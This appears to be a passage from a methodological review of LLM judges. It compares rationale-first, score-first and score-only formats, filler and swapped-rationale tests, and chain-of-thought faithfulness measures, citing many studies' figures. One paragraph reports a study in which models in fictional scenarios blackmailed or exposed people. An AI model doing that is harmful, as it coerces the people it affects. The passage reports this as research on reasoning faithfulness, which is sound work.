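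The choice of filler affects both gaps. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, replaced all the reasoning with a single "...", which removes its length as well as its content. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) instead used the same number of tokens of reasoning about an unrelated problem. The irrelevant text might confuse the model, though, which would make the filler arm do badly and the content of the real rationale look more useful than it is. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found that ordered filler such as dots or counting raised accuracy more than scrambled sequences did, which is a reason to try more than one kind.

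Filler should not contain instructions either. Tang and Lin padded their prompts with sentences such as "Take a moment to consider the excerpt before responding," which might lead the model to use the excerpt more carefully. The amount of padding also differed between conditions. For these reasons, they regard a separate comparison without padding as their cleanest test.

### Replacing the rationale

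If a score depends on the content of a rationale, a different rationale should change it. To test this, an experimenter can replace the rationale with one from another item or one that argues for the opposite verdict. The opposing rationale is more informative because the experimenter can predict which way the score should move. A rationale from another item may lower accuracy merely by confusing the judge.

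*Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) gave models arguments for and against possible answers to everyday questions. Supporting arguments generally raised the models' ratings of an answer's plausibility, and opposing arguments lowered them.

An opposing rationale should not state its verdict. In one of Tang and Lin's experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrote short arguments for assigned answers, and 998 of the 1,000 arguments opened with the answer itself. A model that reads such an argument could copy the answer and ignore the reasons. Removing the verdict from the argument, or comparing the effect of the full argument with that of the verdict alone, would show whether the model responds to the reasons or only copies the answer.

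To check whether wording affects the score, Liu and colleagues had another model paraphrase each rationale while keeping its meaning and length. If the score changes after a faithful paraphrase, the score depends on the rationale's wording and not only on its meaning.

A related design lets the judge write its own rationale and changes an irrelevant cue in the prompt. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) attached true, false or meaningless source labels to the same summaries. The labels should make no difference to a judge that relies on the text.

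### Removing one piece of evidence

An experimenter can edit the rationale to test the effect of a single piece of evidence. In the earlier witness example, the correct answer is 33% with both reports and 50% without the second. The experimenter can remove the second report from the prompt, from the rationale or from both. The table gives the answers of two imaginary judges, one that relies only on the prompt and one that relies only on the rationale.

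| | Rationale covers both reports | Rationale covers only the first |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt contains both reports | Both judges: 33% | Prompt-reliant judge: 33%. Rationale-reliant judge: 50% |
| Prompt contains only the first | Prompt-reliant judge: 50%. Rationale-reliant judge: 33% | Both judges: 50% |

Comparing the two rows within a column gives the *direct effect* of the report, because the evidence in the prompt changes while the rationale stays fixed. Comparing the two columns within a row gives the *indirect effect*, which passes through the rationale. Statisticians call this separation causal mediation analysis.

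Removing the report from both the prompt and the rationale moves each judge from 33% to 50%, so this test can't distinguish between them. The judges give different answers when the report is removed only from the rationale, and the one that stays at 33% is right because the prompt still contains the report. A judge that doesn't react to an edited rationale may therefore be using the prompt correctly.

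Zaman and Srivastava used mediation analysis to study hints about the answer to a question. They found that reasoning can carry part of a hint's influence even if it never mentions the hint. An experimenter therefore cannot rule out an influence just because the rationale does not mention it.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *CRoS* that deleting a reasoning step or inserting an error also changes the information the model has. If the answer then changes, the model may have relied on its reasoning, or it may only have reacted to the new or missing information. They propose shuffling the steps instead, which keeps the content of each one. If the original answer depended on the order of the steps, it should become less probable.

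Shuffling is a suitable test for a calculation in which each step uses the previous result, but a weak test of whether a model integrates evidence. A perfect judge of the two witness reports would reach the same judgement in either order. The same applies to an essay rationale that lists separate strengths and weaknesses.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tried to discourage models from blackmailing or exposing people in fictional scenarios by inserting sentences, such as an expression of doubt, into the models' reasoning. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other contexts had little effect on the final decision. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects. If a handwritten edit does nothing, the model may therefore have ignored it because it did not fit the surrounding text.

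A deleted idea can also return if the model keeps reasoning after the edit, so Macar and colleagues resampled the reasoning until the idea stayed out. In a scoring experiment, asking for the score immediately after the edited rationale may be enough.

Each test has its own weaknesses, so different tests can give different results for the same text. One common test requires the reasoning to mention a hint that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava applied two other tests to reasoning that had failed this one. For some models, more than half of this reasoning passed another test.

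### What a changed or unchanged score shows

An unchanged score does not prove that a rationale was post-hoc. A judge may lean towards calling a proof valid, check each step, find no mistake and give the score it would have given anyway. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, where they track the probability of the final answer after each step of reasoning. If the probability changes, the reasoning probably had some influence. They caution that if it stays the same, that does not prove rationalisation either.

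A better test is to plant a mistake in the proof and run both arms again, with a fresh rationale in the reasoning-first arm. If the score falls much more in that arm than in the score-only arm, the judge can use its reasoning to detect the mistake, so its unchanged score on the original proof is more likely to reflect a real check.

Liu and colleagues' *necessity* measure illustrates the difficulty. Let p be the probability of the model's answer after its own reasoning, and q the probability of the same answer without reasoning:

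necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

The necessity measure is 0 when the reasoning makes no difference and approaches 1 when the answer is almost impossible without it. It fell, as expected, when the researchers trained a model to write reasoning for an answer already in its prompt. But they chose tasks that a small model rarely solved without reasoning. On an easier task, a model that reaches the right answer directly and then checks it carefully also scores near 0.

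High necessity values also need careful interpretation. Necessity is 0.84 when reasoning raises the probability of an answer from 30% to 90%, and 0.83 when the rise is from 90% to 99%, but in a yes/no task only the first increase changes the verdict.

A changed score does not prove improvement, because reasoning can spoil right answers as well as correct wrong ones. Tang and Lin give the exact condition for yes/no decisions. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, h the share of those right answers that the model reverses, and b the share of wrong answers that it reverses. Then:

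change in accuracy = (1 − a)b − ah

Revision raises accuracy only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the judge's initial accuracy, b is the share of its wrong answers that are corrected, and h is the share of its right answers that are reversed. For a judge that is right 90% of the time, this threshold is nine. If reasoning reverses 10% of its right answers, it must correct more than 90% of its wrong ones to raise accuracy. Tang and Lin studied revision after disagreement, but the same arithmetic applies to answers given before and after a rationale.

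Following the content of the rationale is not enough for genuine updating either, because a judge that accepts every argument follows bad arguments as well as good ones. The experimenter also needs to know which answer the evidence warrants.

Kumaran and colleagues calculated the warranted change with Bayes' rule. Suppose a model is 70% confident in answer B, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time recommends answer A, the only alternative. The model's confidence in B should fall to

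(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 50%.

If it falls to 20%, the model has moved in the right direction but too far. If it stays at 70%, the model has ignored useful evidence.

### An invented example with 100 items

Suppose a judge gives yes/no verdicts on 100 items with known answers. These numbers are invented:

| Arm | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Score-only | 70 |
| Filler | 73 |
| Own rationale | 74 |
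| Swapped rationale, arguing for the opposite verdict | 55 |

A comparison of score-only with reasoning-first would credit reasoning with a gain of 4 points. The filler arm divides that gain into two parts:

74 − 70 = (73 − 70) + (74 − 73) = 3 + 1

Three of the four points appear even when the model writes filler, so only one comes from the rationale's content. This division assumes that extra tokens help the model equally whether they form a rationale or filler.

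Accuracy is 19 points lower with the swapped rationale than with the model's own, so a rationale's content can strongly influence the verdict. The drop understates that influence because reversing a wrong yes/no verdict makes it right. For example, if the opposing rationales reversed 29 right verdicts and 10 wrong ones out of 100, they would change 39 verdicts but lower accuracy by only 19 points.

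Strong influence and a gain of one point are compatible. The model's own rationales may usually argue for the verdict it would have given anyway, or they may change many verdicts and be wrong about as often as they are right. Counting the corrected and spoiled items separately shows which it is. Between the filler and own-rationale arms, both of these outcomes give a net gain of one:

| | Wrong verdicts corrected (of 27) | Right verdicts spoiled (of 73) | Net gain |
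|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale rarely matters | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rationale often matters | 12 | 11 | 1 |

In the second case, the rationale seems to change many verdicts, but it helps barely more often than it harms. A user could gain far more by learning when to trust the rationale than by choosing one format for every item. Before concluding this, the experimenter should check how many verdicts change between two identical runs, because ordinary disagreement between runs could account for many of the 23 changes.

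The same counts can be used to test whether a difference could be due to chance. Tang and Lin use the exact *McNemar test*, which considers only items that are right in one arm and wrong in the other, and calculates how often a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly. A 4-point gain is strongest as evidence when four items are corrected and none are spoiled. A fair coin would produce a split that uneven one time in eight, so 100 items are too few to establish even the total gain. The 19-point drop after the swap is statistically significant at the usual 5% level however the changed items are split.

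### The arms and the conclusions they permit

The table applies when every arm branches from the same context, uses the same readout and sampling settings, and differs from its comparison arm by more than repeated runs of the same arm differ from each other.

| Arm | Compare with | What a difference shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-first | Score-only | The request for an explanation affects the score | Whether a rationale before the score would help |
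| Filler | Score-only | Format or extra computation affects the score | Whether another filler would have the same effect |
| Own rationale | Score-only | Reasoning first changes the score overall | Whether content or extra computation is responsible |
| Own rationale | Filler | The content of the rationale affects the score | Whether the change is an improvement, unless the right answers are known |
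| Reworded rationale | Own rationale | The score depends on wording | Whether it also depends on meaning |
| Rationale from another item | Own rationale | The score is sensitive to replacing the rationale | Whether the new content or mere confusion changed the score |
| Rationale for the opposite verdict | Own rationale | If scores move towards the argued side, the judge follows content | Whether the judge's own rationales change its verdicts |
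| Rationale with one piece of evidence removed | Own rationale | If the score moves as the missing evidence predicts, that evidence acts through the rationale | Whether the judge gave it the right weight, unless that weight is known |

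## Judges asked to explain before or after scoring

Most experiments on output order change only the prompt and compare the resulting scores. They don't test filler text or swapped rationales, so they can show that order matters but seldom why it does. Results from 2023 tended to favour reasoning first, while several from 2026 favour scoring first.

### Summaries and chat replies

Chiang and Lee asked GPT-3.5 to rate two collections of texts that people had already rated. SummEval contains 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, and Topical-Chat contains 360 replies in conversations. The table shows the Pearson correlation between the human ratings and the average of 20 ratings from the model. The "free text" prompt asked a question, such as how coherent the summary was, without specifying the form of the answer.

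| Quality rated | Score-only | Free text | Score-first | Reasoning-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval: coherence | 0.344 | 0.460 | 0.557 | 0.635 |
| SummEval: consistency | 0.328 | 0.476 | 0.473 | 0.537 |
| SummEval: fluency | 0.361 | 0.477 | 0.451 | 0.479 |
| SummEval: relevance | 0.353 | 0.324 | 0.509 | 0.444 |
| Topical-Chat: naturalness | 0.408 | 0.464 | 0.524 | 0.573 |
| Topical-Chat: coherence | 0.443 | 0.524 | 0.477 | 0.486 |
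| Topical-Chat: engagingness | 0.557 | 0.611 | 0.567 | 0.628 |
| Topical-Chat: groundedness | 0.358 | 0.563 | 0.580 | 0.725 |

Score-first beat score-only on all eight qualities. Chiang and Lee based on this result their conjecture that a model rates better when it expects to explain its rating. But free text produced about three quarters of the same gain, averaged over the qualities, even though most of its responses contained no explanation. Most of the improvement may therefore come from no longer demanding "scores ONLY", or from asking a more specific question.

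Judges that reasoned before scoring did better than judges that scored first on seven of the eight qualities, all except relevance. Chiang and Lee nevertheless found no significant difference between the two orders, and suggested averaging the ratings from both.

The Topical-Chat results also contain at least one apparent copying error. The main table gives the same four Kendall correlations for both orders, while an appendix table gives different ones for score-first. The Pearson figures are safer but also have a problem. The appendix calculates Pearson's r within each conversation and then averages, which changes the figures for every format except reasoning-first. If the reasoning-first figures belong to the appendix, they should be compared with the score-first figures there, and each order then does better on two qualities. On groundedness, for example, score-first would lead 0.771 to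 0.725. The SummEval figures don't have this problem, so they are better evidence.

Even on SummEval, the better order depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. When the model rated consistency, reasoning-first had the higher correlation at a temperature of 1.0, but score-first had the higher one at 0.7 (0.468 to 0.448) and at 0.3 (0.482 to 0.439). For relevance, the reasoning-first correlation fell from 0.444 at the highest temperature to 0.319 at the lowest, while the score-first correlation stayed near 0.5. Less random sampling produces less varied rationales, so averaging over them helps less. But the runs at lower temperatures also averaged only 5 ratings instead of 20, which could have had the same effect.

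Scoring first worked better for relevance at every temperature, and also when the researchers gave the model a persona. A relevance rating depends on whether the summary selects the important content of a whole article, and a short analysis can mention only some of that content. This would fit the argument that written analysis leaves out evidence, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

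The prompts differed in wording as well as order. The reasoning-first prompt told the model to analyse the text "regarding the evaluation criteria", while the score-first prompt asked only for an explanation of the rating. This difference could matter, judging by results from an older fluency prompt that used a scale of 1 to 3, whereas the human raters had used a scale of 1 to 5 and different criteria. Chiang and Lee found that these mismatches significantly lowered agreement with people when the model analysed first, probably because it then followed the prompt's criteria closely. The quality of the rubric may therefore matter more when a judge reasons first.

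### Accuracy and harshness

Pelrine and colleagues compared ratings of political statements with a clearer standard, the published verdicts of fact-checkers. In the score-first prompt, they asked for the score, a vertical bar and then the reasoning. In the reasoning-first prompt, they told the model not to begin with a number or state its score before completing its analysis.

The two-point advantage for reasoning-first, described earlier, comes from the study's only comparison of the two orders within one version of GPT-4. The appendix also compares reasoning-first with score-only on the March 2023 version, where accuracy on the same statements was 68.4% with reasoning first and 64.9% with the score alone. Results from different versions are not comparable, because the reasoning-first prompt was 3.5 points less accurate on the June version than on the March version, a larger difference than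 the gap between the two orders.

A general shift in the scores could explain the gain over score-only. The researchers used a threshold of 50 on the 0 to 100 scale to decide whether GPT-4 had judged a statement true or false. Raising the threshold for score-only answers to 71, a value chosen on separate data, increased accuracy from 64.9% to 68.2%, which is close to the reasoning-first result at a threshold of 50. Writing an analysis may have helped GPT-4 tell true statements from false ones, or it may only have lowered the scores of both. AUC would distinguish these explanations.

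Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, found that changing the output order led to large changes in average scores. They collected 25 sets of model-written dialogues, each with at least one problem such as repetition or contradiction. Four versions of GPT rated each set from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems), ten times in each format. To change the order, the researchers swapped the "score" and "reasons" fields in a JSON template. The table shows the average severity scores.

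| Model version | Score-only | Score-first | Reasoning-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 6.18 | 6.76 | 7.99 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |

With the June version of GPT-4, asking for reasons after the score hardly changed the average score, but asking for them before the score raised it by about two points. The rise did not seem to depend on the template's wording. The first template told the model to "point out the issues", which could encourage fault-finding, but the average rose by a similar amount, from 3.39 to 5.58, with a second template that asked only for the reasons for the rating. With the November version, reasoning first lowered the average slightly with both templates.

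Chen and colleagues report that the June version gave similar reasons in both orders, even though the scores differed. A reader would therefore have had trouble guessing the score from the reasons alone.

The prompts also had five special rules. For example, the judge had to prioritise the number of problems over their impact, and give extra weight to areas with serious problems instead of averaging across areas. When the researchers removed the rules and rescored one dialogue set, most scores fell and the differences between formats shrank. This fits the fluency example above. In both cases, reasoning first seems to make the judge apply the written instructions more strictly, and some of the instructions here favoured harsher scores.

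The researchers had no human ratings for the dialogues, so the higher scores do not show greater accuracy. Every set contained a known problem, which makes an average near 3 look lenient, but nobody established the correct severity. If the shift was the same for every set, it would not change which dialogues ranked worst.

### Newer tests that favour scoring first

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BoRP*, wanted to measure how satisfied users were with a commercial chat assistant. Their method reads a score from a model's internal activations without generating any text, but they also tested three ordinary prompts as baselines. They compared the results with experts' ratings of 700 conversations on a scale from 1 to 5.

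The score-first and reasoning-first prompts contained identically worded steps and differed almost only in the output format and its examples. Both required a one-sentence rationale. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, with Pearson's r in brackets.

| Model | Reasoning-first | Score-first | Score-only |
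|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.245 (0.476) | 0.564 (0.577) | 0.565 (0.582) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.577 (0.590) | 0.587 (0.612) | 0.620 (0.623) |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.690 (0.710) | 0.733 (0.737) | 0.697 (0.698) |

Score-first did better than reasoning-first with all three models, but the margins varied greatly. For Qwen3-14B, the difference in alpha was only 0.010, which is smaller than the roughly 0.03 by which the model's best result varied between subsets of the data. For Qwen3-Max, the difference was 0.043, which is larger than the corresponding variation of about 0.02.

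Qwen2.5-14B showed the largest effect. When it wrote a sentence before scoring, its alpha fell by more than half, but its Pearson correlation fell by only about a sixth. Much of the drop in alpha therefore probably came from changes in the level or spread of its scores, which rescaling could partly correct.

Sun and colleagues interpret the Qwen3-Max result as confirmation that stronger models benefit from explicit reasoning steps, but the written reasoning cannot be responsible because it came after the score. The instructions are a more likely cause. Both prompts that asked for a rationale told the model to formulate it before assigning a score, even when the rationale appeared second in the output, and the score-only prompt omitted this step. The Qwen3-Max result thus agrees with Chiang and Lee's finding that asking for an explanation can help a score that precedes it. The results for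 the two smaller models do not, since score-only matched or beat score-first for both.

As described earlier, the OLMo2-32B judge in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* also agreed more closely with people when it scored before explaining. It rated fluency and similar qualities on a scale of only three points.

The clearest advantage for answering first comes from a task with a single right answer. Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, showed two Qwen2.5-VL models pictures from the Arab world, each with three plausible statements about it. The models had to name the one true statement and justify the choice. On 500 pictures, the model with 7 billion parameters had an error rate of 9.2% when it reasoned first and 5.0% when it answered first. The model with 3 billion parameters had an error rate of 14.2% when it reasoned first and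 8.2% when it answered first, which is lower than the larger model's rate when reasoning first.

Hoque and Hossain also counted how individual answers changed. For the larger model, answering first corrected 29 errors and introduced 8, a split that would rarely occur by chance (p = 0.00075). Another two answers moved from one wrong statement to the other, whereas random switching would have moved about half of the changed errors there.

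Reasoning first can also fail because the model runs out of space before it answers. InternVL2, a model from another family, did this on 16 of the 500 pictures. Excluding those cases lowered its reasoning-first error rate only from 9.8% to 9.3%, so unfinished answers account for little of the difference between the orders.

Hoque and Hossain suspect that a fluent rationale makes the model rely more on what is plausible and less on what the picture shows. Their comparison cannot confirm this, because any long text between the picture and the answer might make the answer worse.

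Differences in sampling may partly explain why these results disagree with those of 2023. Chiang and Lee averaged 20 ratings, each given after a fresh rationale, while Hoque and Hossain always took the most likely token and so relied on a single rationale. If the harm comes from individual bad rationales, averaging should remove part of it. The tasks, models and rationale lengths also differed, and any of these could matter.

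### Field order in JSON

JSON output makes it easy to compare the two orders cleanly, because the experimenter can swap the explanation and score fields without changing the rest of the prompt. Chen and colleagues did this, as did *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), which studies judges whose verdicts help train other models.

A test of output order also has to keep the field names the same. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) found that changing only the field names could substantially raise or lower accuracy on school maths problems, depending on the model. A developer who moves "explanation" ahead of the score and renames it "step_by_step_analysis" has therefore changed the instructions as well as the order.

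*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) compared both orders on 500 real-world claims. Each prompt supplied a claim and the evidence about it, and the model returned JSON containing a true/false verdict and a justification of about 48 tokens.

| Model | Accuracy, verdict first | Accuracy, justification first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, with native reasoning | 89.5% | 88.0% |
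| LLaDA-8B | 86.2% | 89.0% |

Each figure comes from a single run and has a standard error of 1.4 to 2.1 points, so none of the three differences is good evidence that order mattered. The study therefore neither confirms nor rules out an effect as small as the two points that Pelrine and colleagues found.

Judging supplied evidence may also take few steps that depend on earlier ones. By contrast, *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) reports that models that write from left to right lose much of their accuracy on reasoning questions when they have to give the answer before the reasoning.

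LLaDA-8B is a *diffusion* language model, which starts with blanks in every position and can fill them in any order, so the verdict's position in the text doesn't show when the model filled it in. Whichever field came first, LLaDA filled in the verdict within the first few steps. When Devasier blocked the verdict until 90% of the justification was in place, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.9%. Requesting the justification first had not caused such a drop, because the model still filled in the verdict early.

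Qwen3-8B did its native reasoning before writing either field, so its verdict could draw on that reasoning in both formats. GPT-3.5, Qwen2.5 and the early versions of GPT-4 had no native reasoning, so the large effects of order in those older models may not appear in current ones.

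## Judges with and without reasoning

Some studies compare a judge that reasons with one that gives only a score or verdict, and they disagree about which is more accurate. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in whether the judge scores answers or picks the better of two, how the researchers read the score, and whether the developer trained the model to reason.

### Short explanations before a score

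Wang, Zhang and Choi's 2025 study tested GPT-4o and three small open-weight judges, one of which, Prometheus-2-7B, is specialised for evaluating other models. The study used two sets of answer pairs for which people had established the better answer. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in four categories: ordinary chat, hard chat, safety, and reasoning (maths and code). The second set was the 1,132 MT-Bench pairs on which the human judges were unanimous. The prompts for scoring single answers were almost identical, but one asked for "a short explanation" before the score.

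The judges scored answers from 1 to 9, either one at a time or two in the same prompt. Four judges, two ways of scoring and five sets of pairs (MT-Bench and the four RewardBench categories) make 40 comparisons. With the mean as the readout, judges were more accurate without reasoning in 30 of the 40. Llama-3.1-8B and Prometheus each did better without reasoning in 9 of 10 comparisons, and GPT-4o and Mistral-7B each did so in 6 of 10.

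The table shows accuracy on RewardBench when the judges scored one answer at a time.

| Judge | Most likely score, with reasoning | Most likely score, without | Mean score, with reasoning | Mean score, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

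Removing the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean but by only 1.4 points with the most likely score. On MT-Bench, whether reasoning helped Llama depended on the readout. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 71.9% to 74.9% with the most likely score but lowered it from 81.5% to 78.7% with the mean.

Wang and colleagues attribute the small judges' losses to sharpening. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of Llama's scores fell from 0.101 without reasoning to 0.060 with it, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.103 to 0.039. But with the mean, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped by only 0.6 points and Llama's by 6.6, so the amount of sharpening does not predict the loss in accuracy. GPT-4o's explanations may have been right more often, so relying on one of them lowered its accuracy less.

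Without reasoning, the judges also gave both answers the same most likely score more often. Llama did so for 35% of the RewardBench pairs, compared with 27% with reasoning. There was often still a real preference in these ties, since the mean score favored the correct answer in 69% of Llama's ties without reasoning.

These results apply to one short rationale per score. Averaging over several rationales would have restored some of the lost spread, but Wang and colleagues did not do this. They also tried only one reasoning prompt for each way of judging.

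### Choosing the better of two answers

The small judges did need reasoning when their only task was to name the better answer. The table shows their accuracy when Wang and colleagues averaged each judge's probabilities over both orders of the answers. Guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | RewardBench, with reasoning | RewardBench, without | MT-Bench, with reasoning | MT-Bench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
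| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 90.5% | 87.3% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 68.6% | 80.0% | 76.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.9% | 59.1% | 73.5% | 65.5% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 69.7% | 48.8% | 75.4% | 33.4% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers requires a more powerful judge, so for a small model the benefit of reasoning outweighs the loss of spread. That cannot fully explain Prometheus's 33.4% on MT-Bench, because a judge whose only problem was that it could not compare answers would score near 50%. The output format may also have been a poor fit for Prometheus.

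Small judges can avoid most of this problem by scoring both answers in one prompt. This raised Llama's accuracy without reasoning on RewardBench from 68.6% to 76.8%, and Prometheus's from 48.8% to 70.8%. Wang and colleagues point out that writing the individual scores can act as an intermediate step.

Reasoning made GPT-4o slightly more accurate on MT-Bench but worse calibrated. Its mean squared error rose from 0.101 without reasoning to 0.136 with it. This measure is the Brier score when people agree unanimously, but it also covered pairs on which people disagreed. After reasoning, GPT-4o was nearly certain of almost every verdict, which is a poor forecast when human votes are split.

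The same near-certainty affects *position bias*, a judge's tendency to change its preference when the two answers swap places. On RewardBench, GPT-4o's preference shifted by about the same amount on average with reasoning (0.086) and without it (0.087), on a scale from 0 to 1. But the average squared shift was 0.083 with reasoning and 0.037 without, so nearly all of the shift with reasoning came from complete reversals, while more of the shift without it came from small changes, which still leave a usable preference after averaging over the two orders.

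Intermediate steps also did not help GPT-4o when it ranked six answers at once. On the RM-Bench benchmark, it ordered 69.4% of pairs correctly when it wrote the ranking directly, but 61.7% when it first compared every pair. It wrote those comparisons as symbols with no explanation, so misleading prose did not cause the drop.

### Ties and repeated runs

A judge can also give contradictory verdicts on an identical prompt. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare fixed answers from two models to 500 coding and maths prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark. The judge saw each pair in both orders and chose one of five verdicts each time, from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, with a tie in the middle. Yorke averaged the two verdicts and recorded a win, loss or tie for each prompt.

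The experiment covered every combination of two sets of criteria, two output formats (reasoning before the verdict, or the verdict label alone), and prompts with or without a sentence describing the task. Yorke ran each of the eight combinations at least twice on the same day, with the same model version and a temperature of zero.

| Criteria | Task description | Ties, with reasoning | Ties, label only | Changed on rerun, with reasoning | Changed on rerun, label only |
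|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard's own | No | 18.5% | 43.5% | 21.2% | 5.6% |
| Arena-Hard's own | Yes | 18.2% | 41.0% | 17.7% | 7.0% |
| Accuracy first | No | 21.1% | 52.7% | 19.3% | 2.0% |
| Accuracy first | Yes | 19.3% | 50.6% | 19.3% | 3.4% |

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, but a hosted model's output can still vary between runs. Tiny numerical differences may change which of two almost equally likely words is picked, and the rest of the rationale then follows from that word. A long rationale has hundreds of places where this can happen, while a bare label has very few. Yorke's reruns measured the variation but did not establish its cause. Thieffry and Martinc give this explanation for a similar result in their readability study. When they ran the same model and prompts twice, on different hardware and with different context lengths, 11.3%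 of 567 texts received different grades. With a graded example for each level in the prompts, 23.1% did.

A repeatable verdict can still be wrong, since a judge that called every comparison a tie would always agree with itself. With reasoning, GPT-4.1's verdicts were least stable on close comparisons. On prompts that had been exact ties in a separate run, 43.4% of outcomes changed between reruns, compared with about 5% where the preference had been strongest. Calling many close comparisons ties makes a label-only judge more repeatable, but more accurate only if the answers are equally good.

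Yorke could check correctness for only four prompts. On one of them, GPT-4.1 with reasoning judged a program that failed all three of the prompt's worked examples decisively better than one that passed them. The same setup reversed that verdict three months later.

The tie rate is also hard to interpret, because the average is zero both when the judge gives a tie in each order and when it favours whichever answer comes first by the same margin. An increase in ties could therefore reflect more undecided verdicts or more position bias.

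The output formats also differed in more than reasoning. With Arena-Hard's own criteria, the label-only prompt dropped the instructions to write a reference answer, compare both answers with it and correct any mistakes, so Yorke attributes the effect to all these changes together. The accuracy-first prompts isolate reasoning better, because neither asked for a reference answer and the label-only version dropped little besides the request for analysis. Ties still rose from 21.1% to 52.7% and changes on rerun fell from 19.3% to 2.0%, so the missing reference answer is unlikely to be the main cause.

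Switching from the default prompt to the label-only one changed the outcome on 41.6% of prompts. Most of these became ties (31.4% of all prompts), and only 4.0% went from one winner to the other. If GPT-4.1 resembles the judges that Wang and colleagues tested, its token probabilities may still show a preference in many of the ties.

Reasoning does not always produce as much disagreement as Yorke found. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran Gemini 2.5 Pro ten times on 50 Arena-Hard prompts, at temperature zero and with the smallest reasoning budget the model accepts. On average, 6.4% of its verdicts flipped. Yorke chose two evenly matched models and combined two calls for each prompt, and both choices make a changed outcome more likely.

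A higher temperature also makes verdicts vary more. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, cite earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at a temperature of 0, but as little as 70% of the time at 1. Taking a majority vote over several runs helps, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs. Even with enough runs, the vote gives only the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong.

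Label-only judges look worse on another kind of consistency. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) checked whether the answer with the higher individual score also won the direct comparison. On an easier set of questions, the two methods generally agreed less often when the explanation was removed. On a harder set, weaker models were often much less consistent without the explanation, while a few of the strongest stayed level or improved slightly.

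### Judges trained to reason

Native reasoning works much better than the short explanations in Wang and colleagues' study. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested three small Qwen3 models, whose native reasoning users can switch on or off. The models judged which answer in each RewardBench pair was better, and the researchers presented every pair in both orders.

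| RewardBench category | Qwen3-1.7B, off | Qwen3-1.7B, on | Qwen3-4B, off | Qwen3-4B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 86.5% | 93.0% | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 46.6% | 60.1% | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 71.6% | 71.7% | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 65.8% | 86.9% | 77.1% | 96.1% |

Jayarao and colleagues also counted how often each mode of the 4B model was right when the other was wrong. In hard chat, native reasoning corrected 57% of the other mode's wrong verdicts and turned 7% of its right ones wrong. The first rate is more than eight times the second. For a judge that starts out right 60% of the time, any ratio above 1.5 raises accuracy.

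For the 4B model, native reasoning took 1.5 to 2.5 times as much computation as the non-reasoning mode. Using three times as much computation for repeated non-reasoning verdicts raised accuracy by less than two points in every category, so extra computation was far more useful for reasoning than for repeated verdicts. But on safety, a detailed list of criteria did better than reasoning. The list raised the 4B judge's accuracy to 95.3% with reasoning off, compared with 87.7% for reasoning without the list.

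The same judge was also harder to sway with reasoning on. When the two answers were swapped, it kept its verdict in 91.3% of cases with reasoning on and 83.4% with it off. When another model padded the worse answer with extra text, the figures were 83.5% and 73.9%. These results partly repeat the accuracy result, because a judge that is right 96% of the time across both orders can change its verdict on at most 8% of pairs. One exception was in hard chat, where labels naming the supposed source of an answer changed slightly more verdicts with reasoning on.

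The non-reasoning judge probably wrote an explanation too. By the study's estimates, the 4B model's output with reasoning off took 18% to 30% as much computation as reading the prompt, depending on the category, and a bare verdict needs far less. The study may therefore have compared long native reasoning with a short visible explanation. Sampling settings also differed slightly between the modes.

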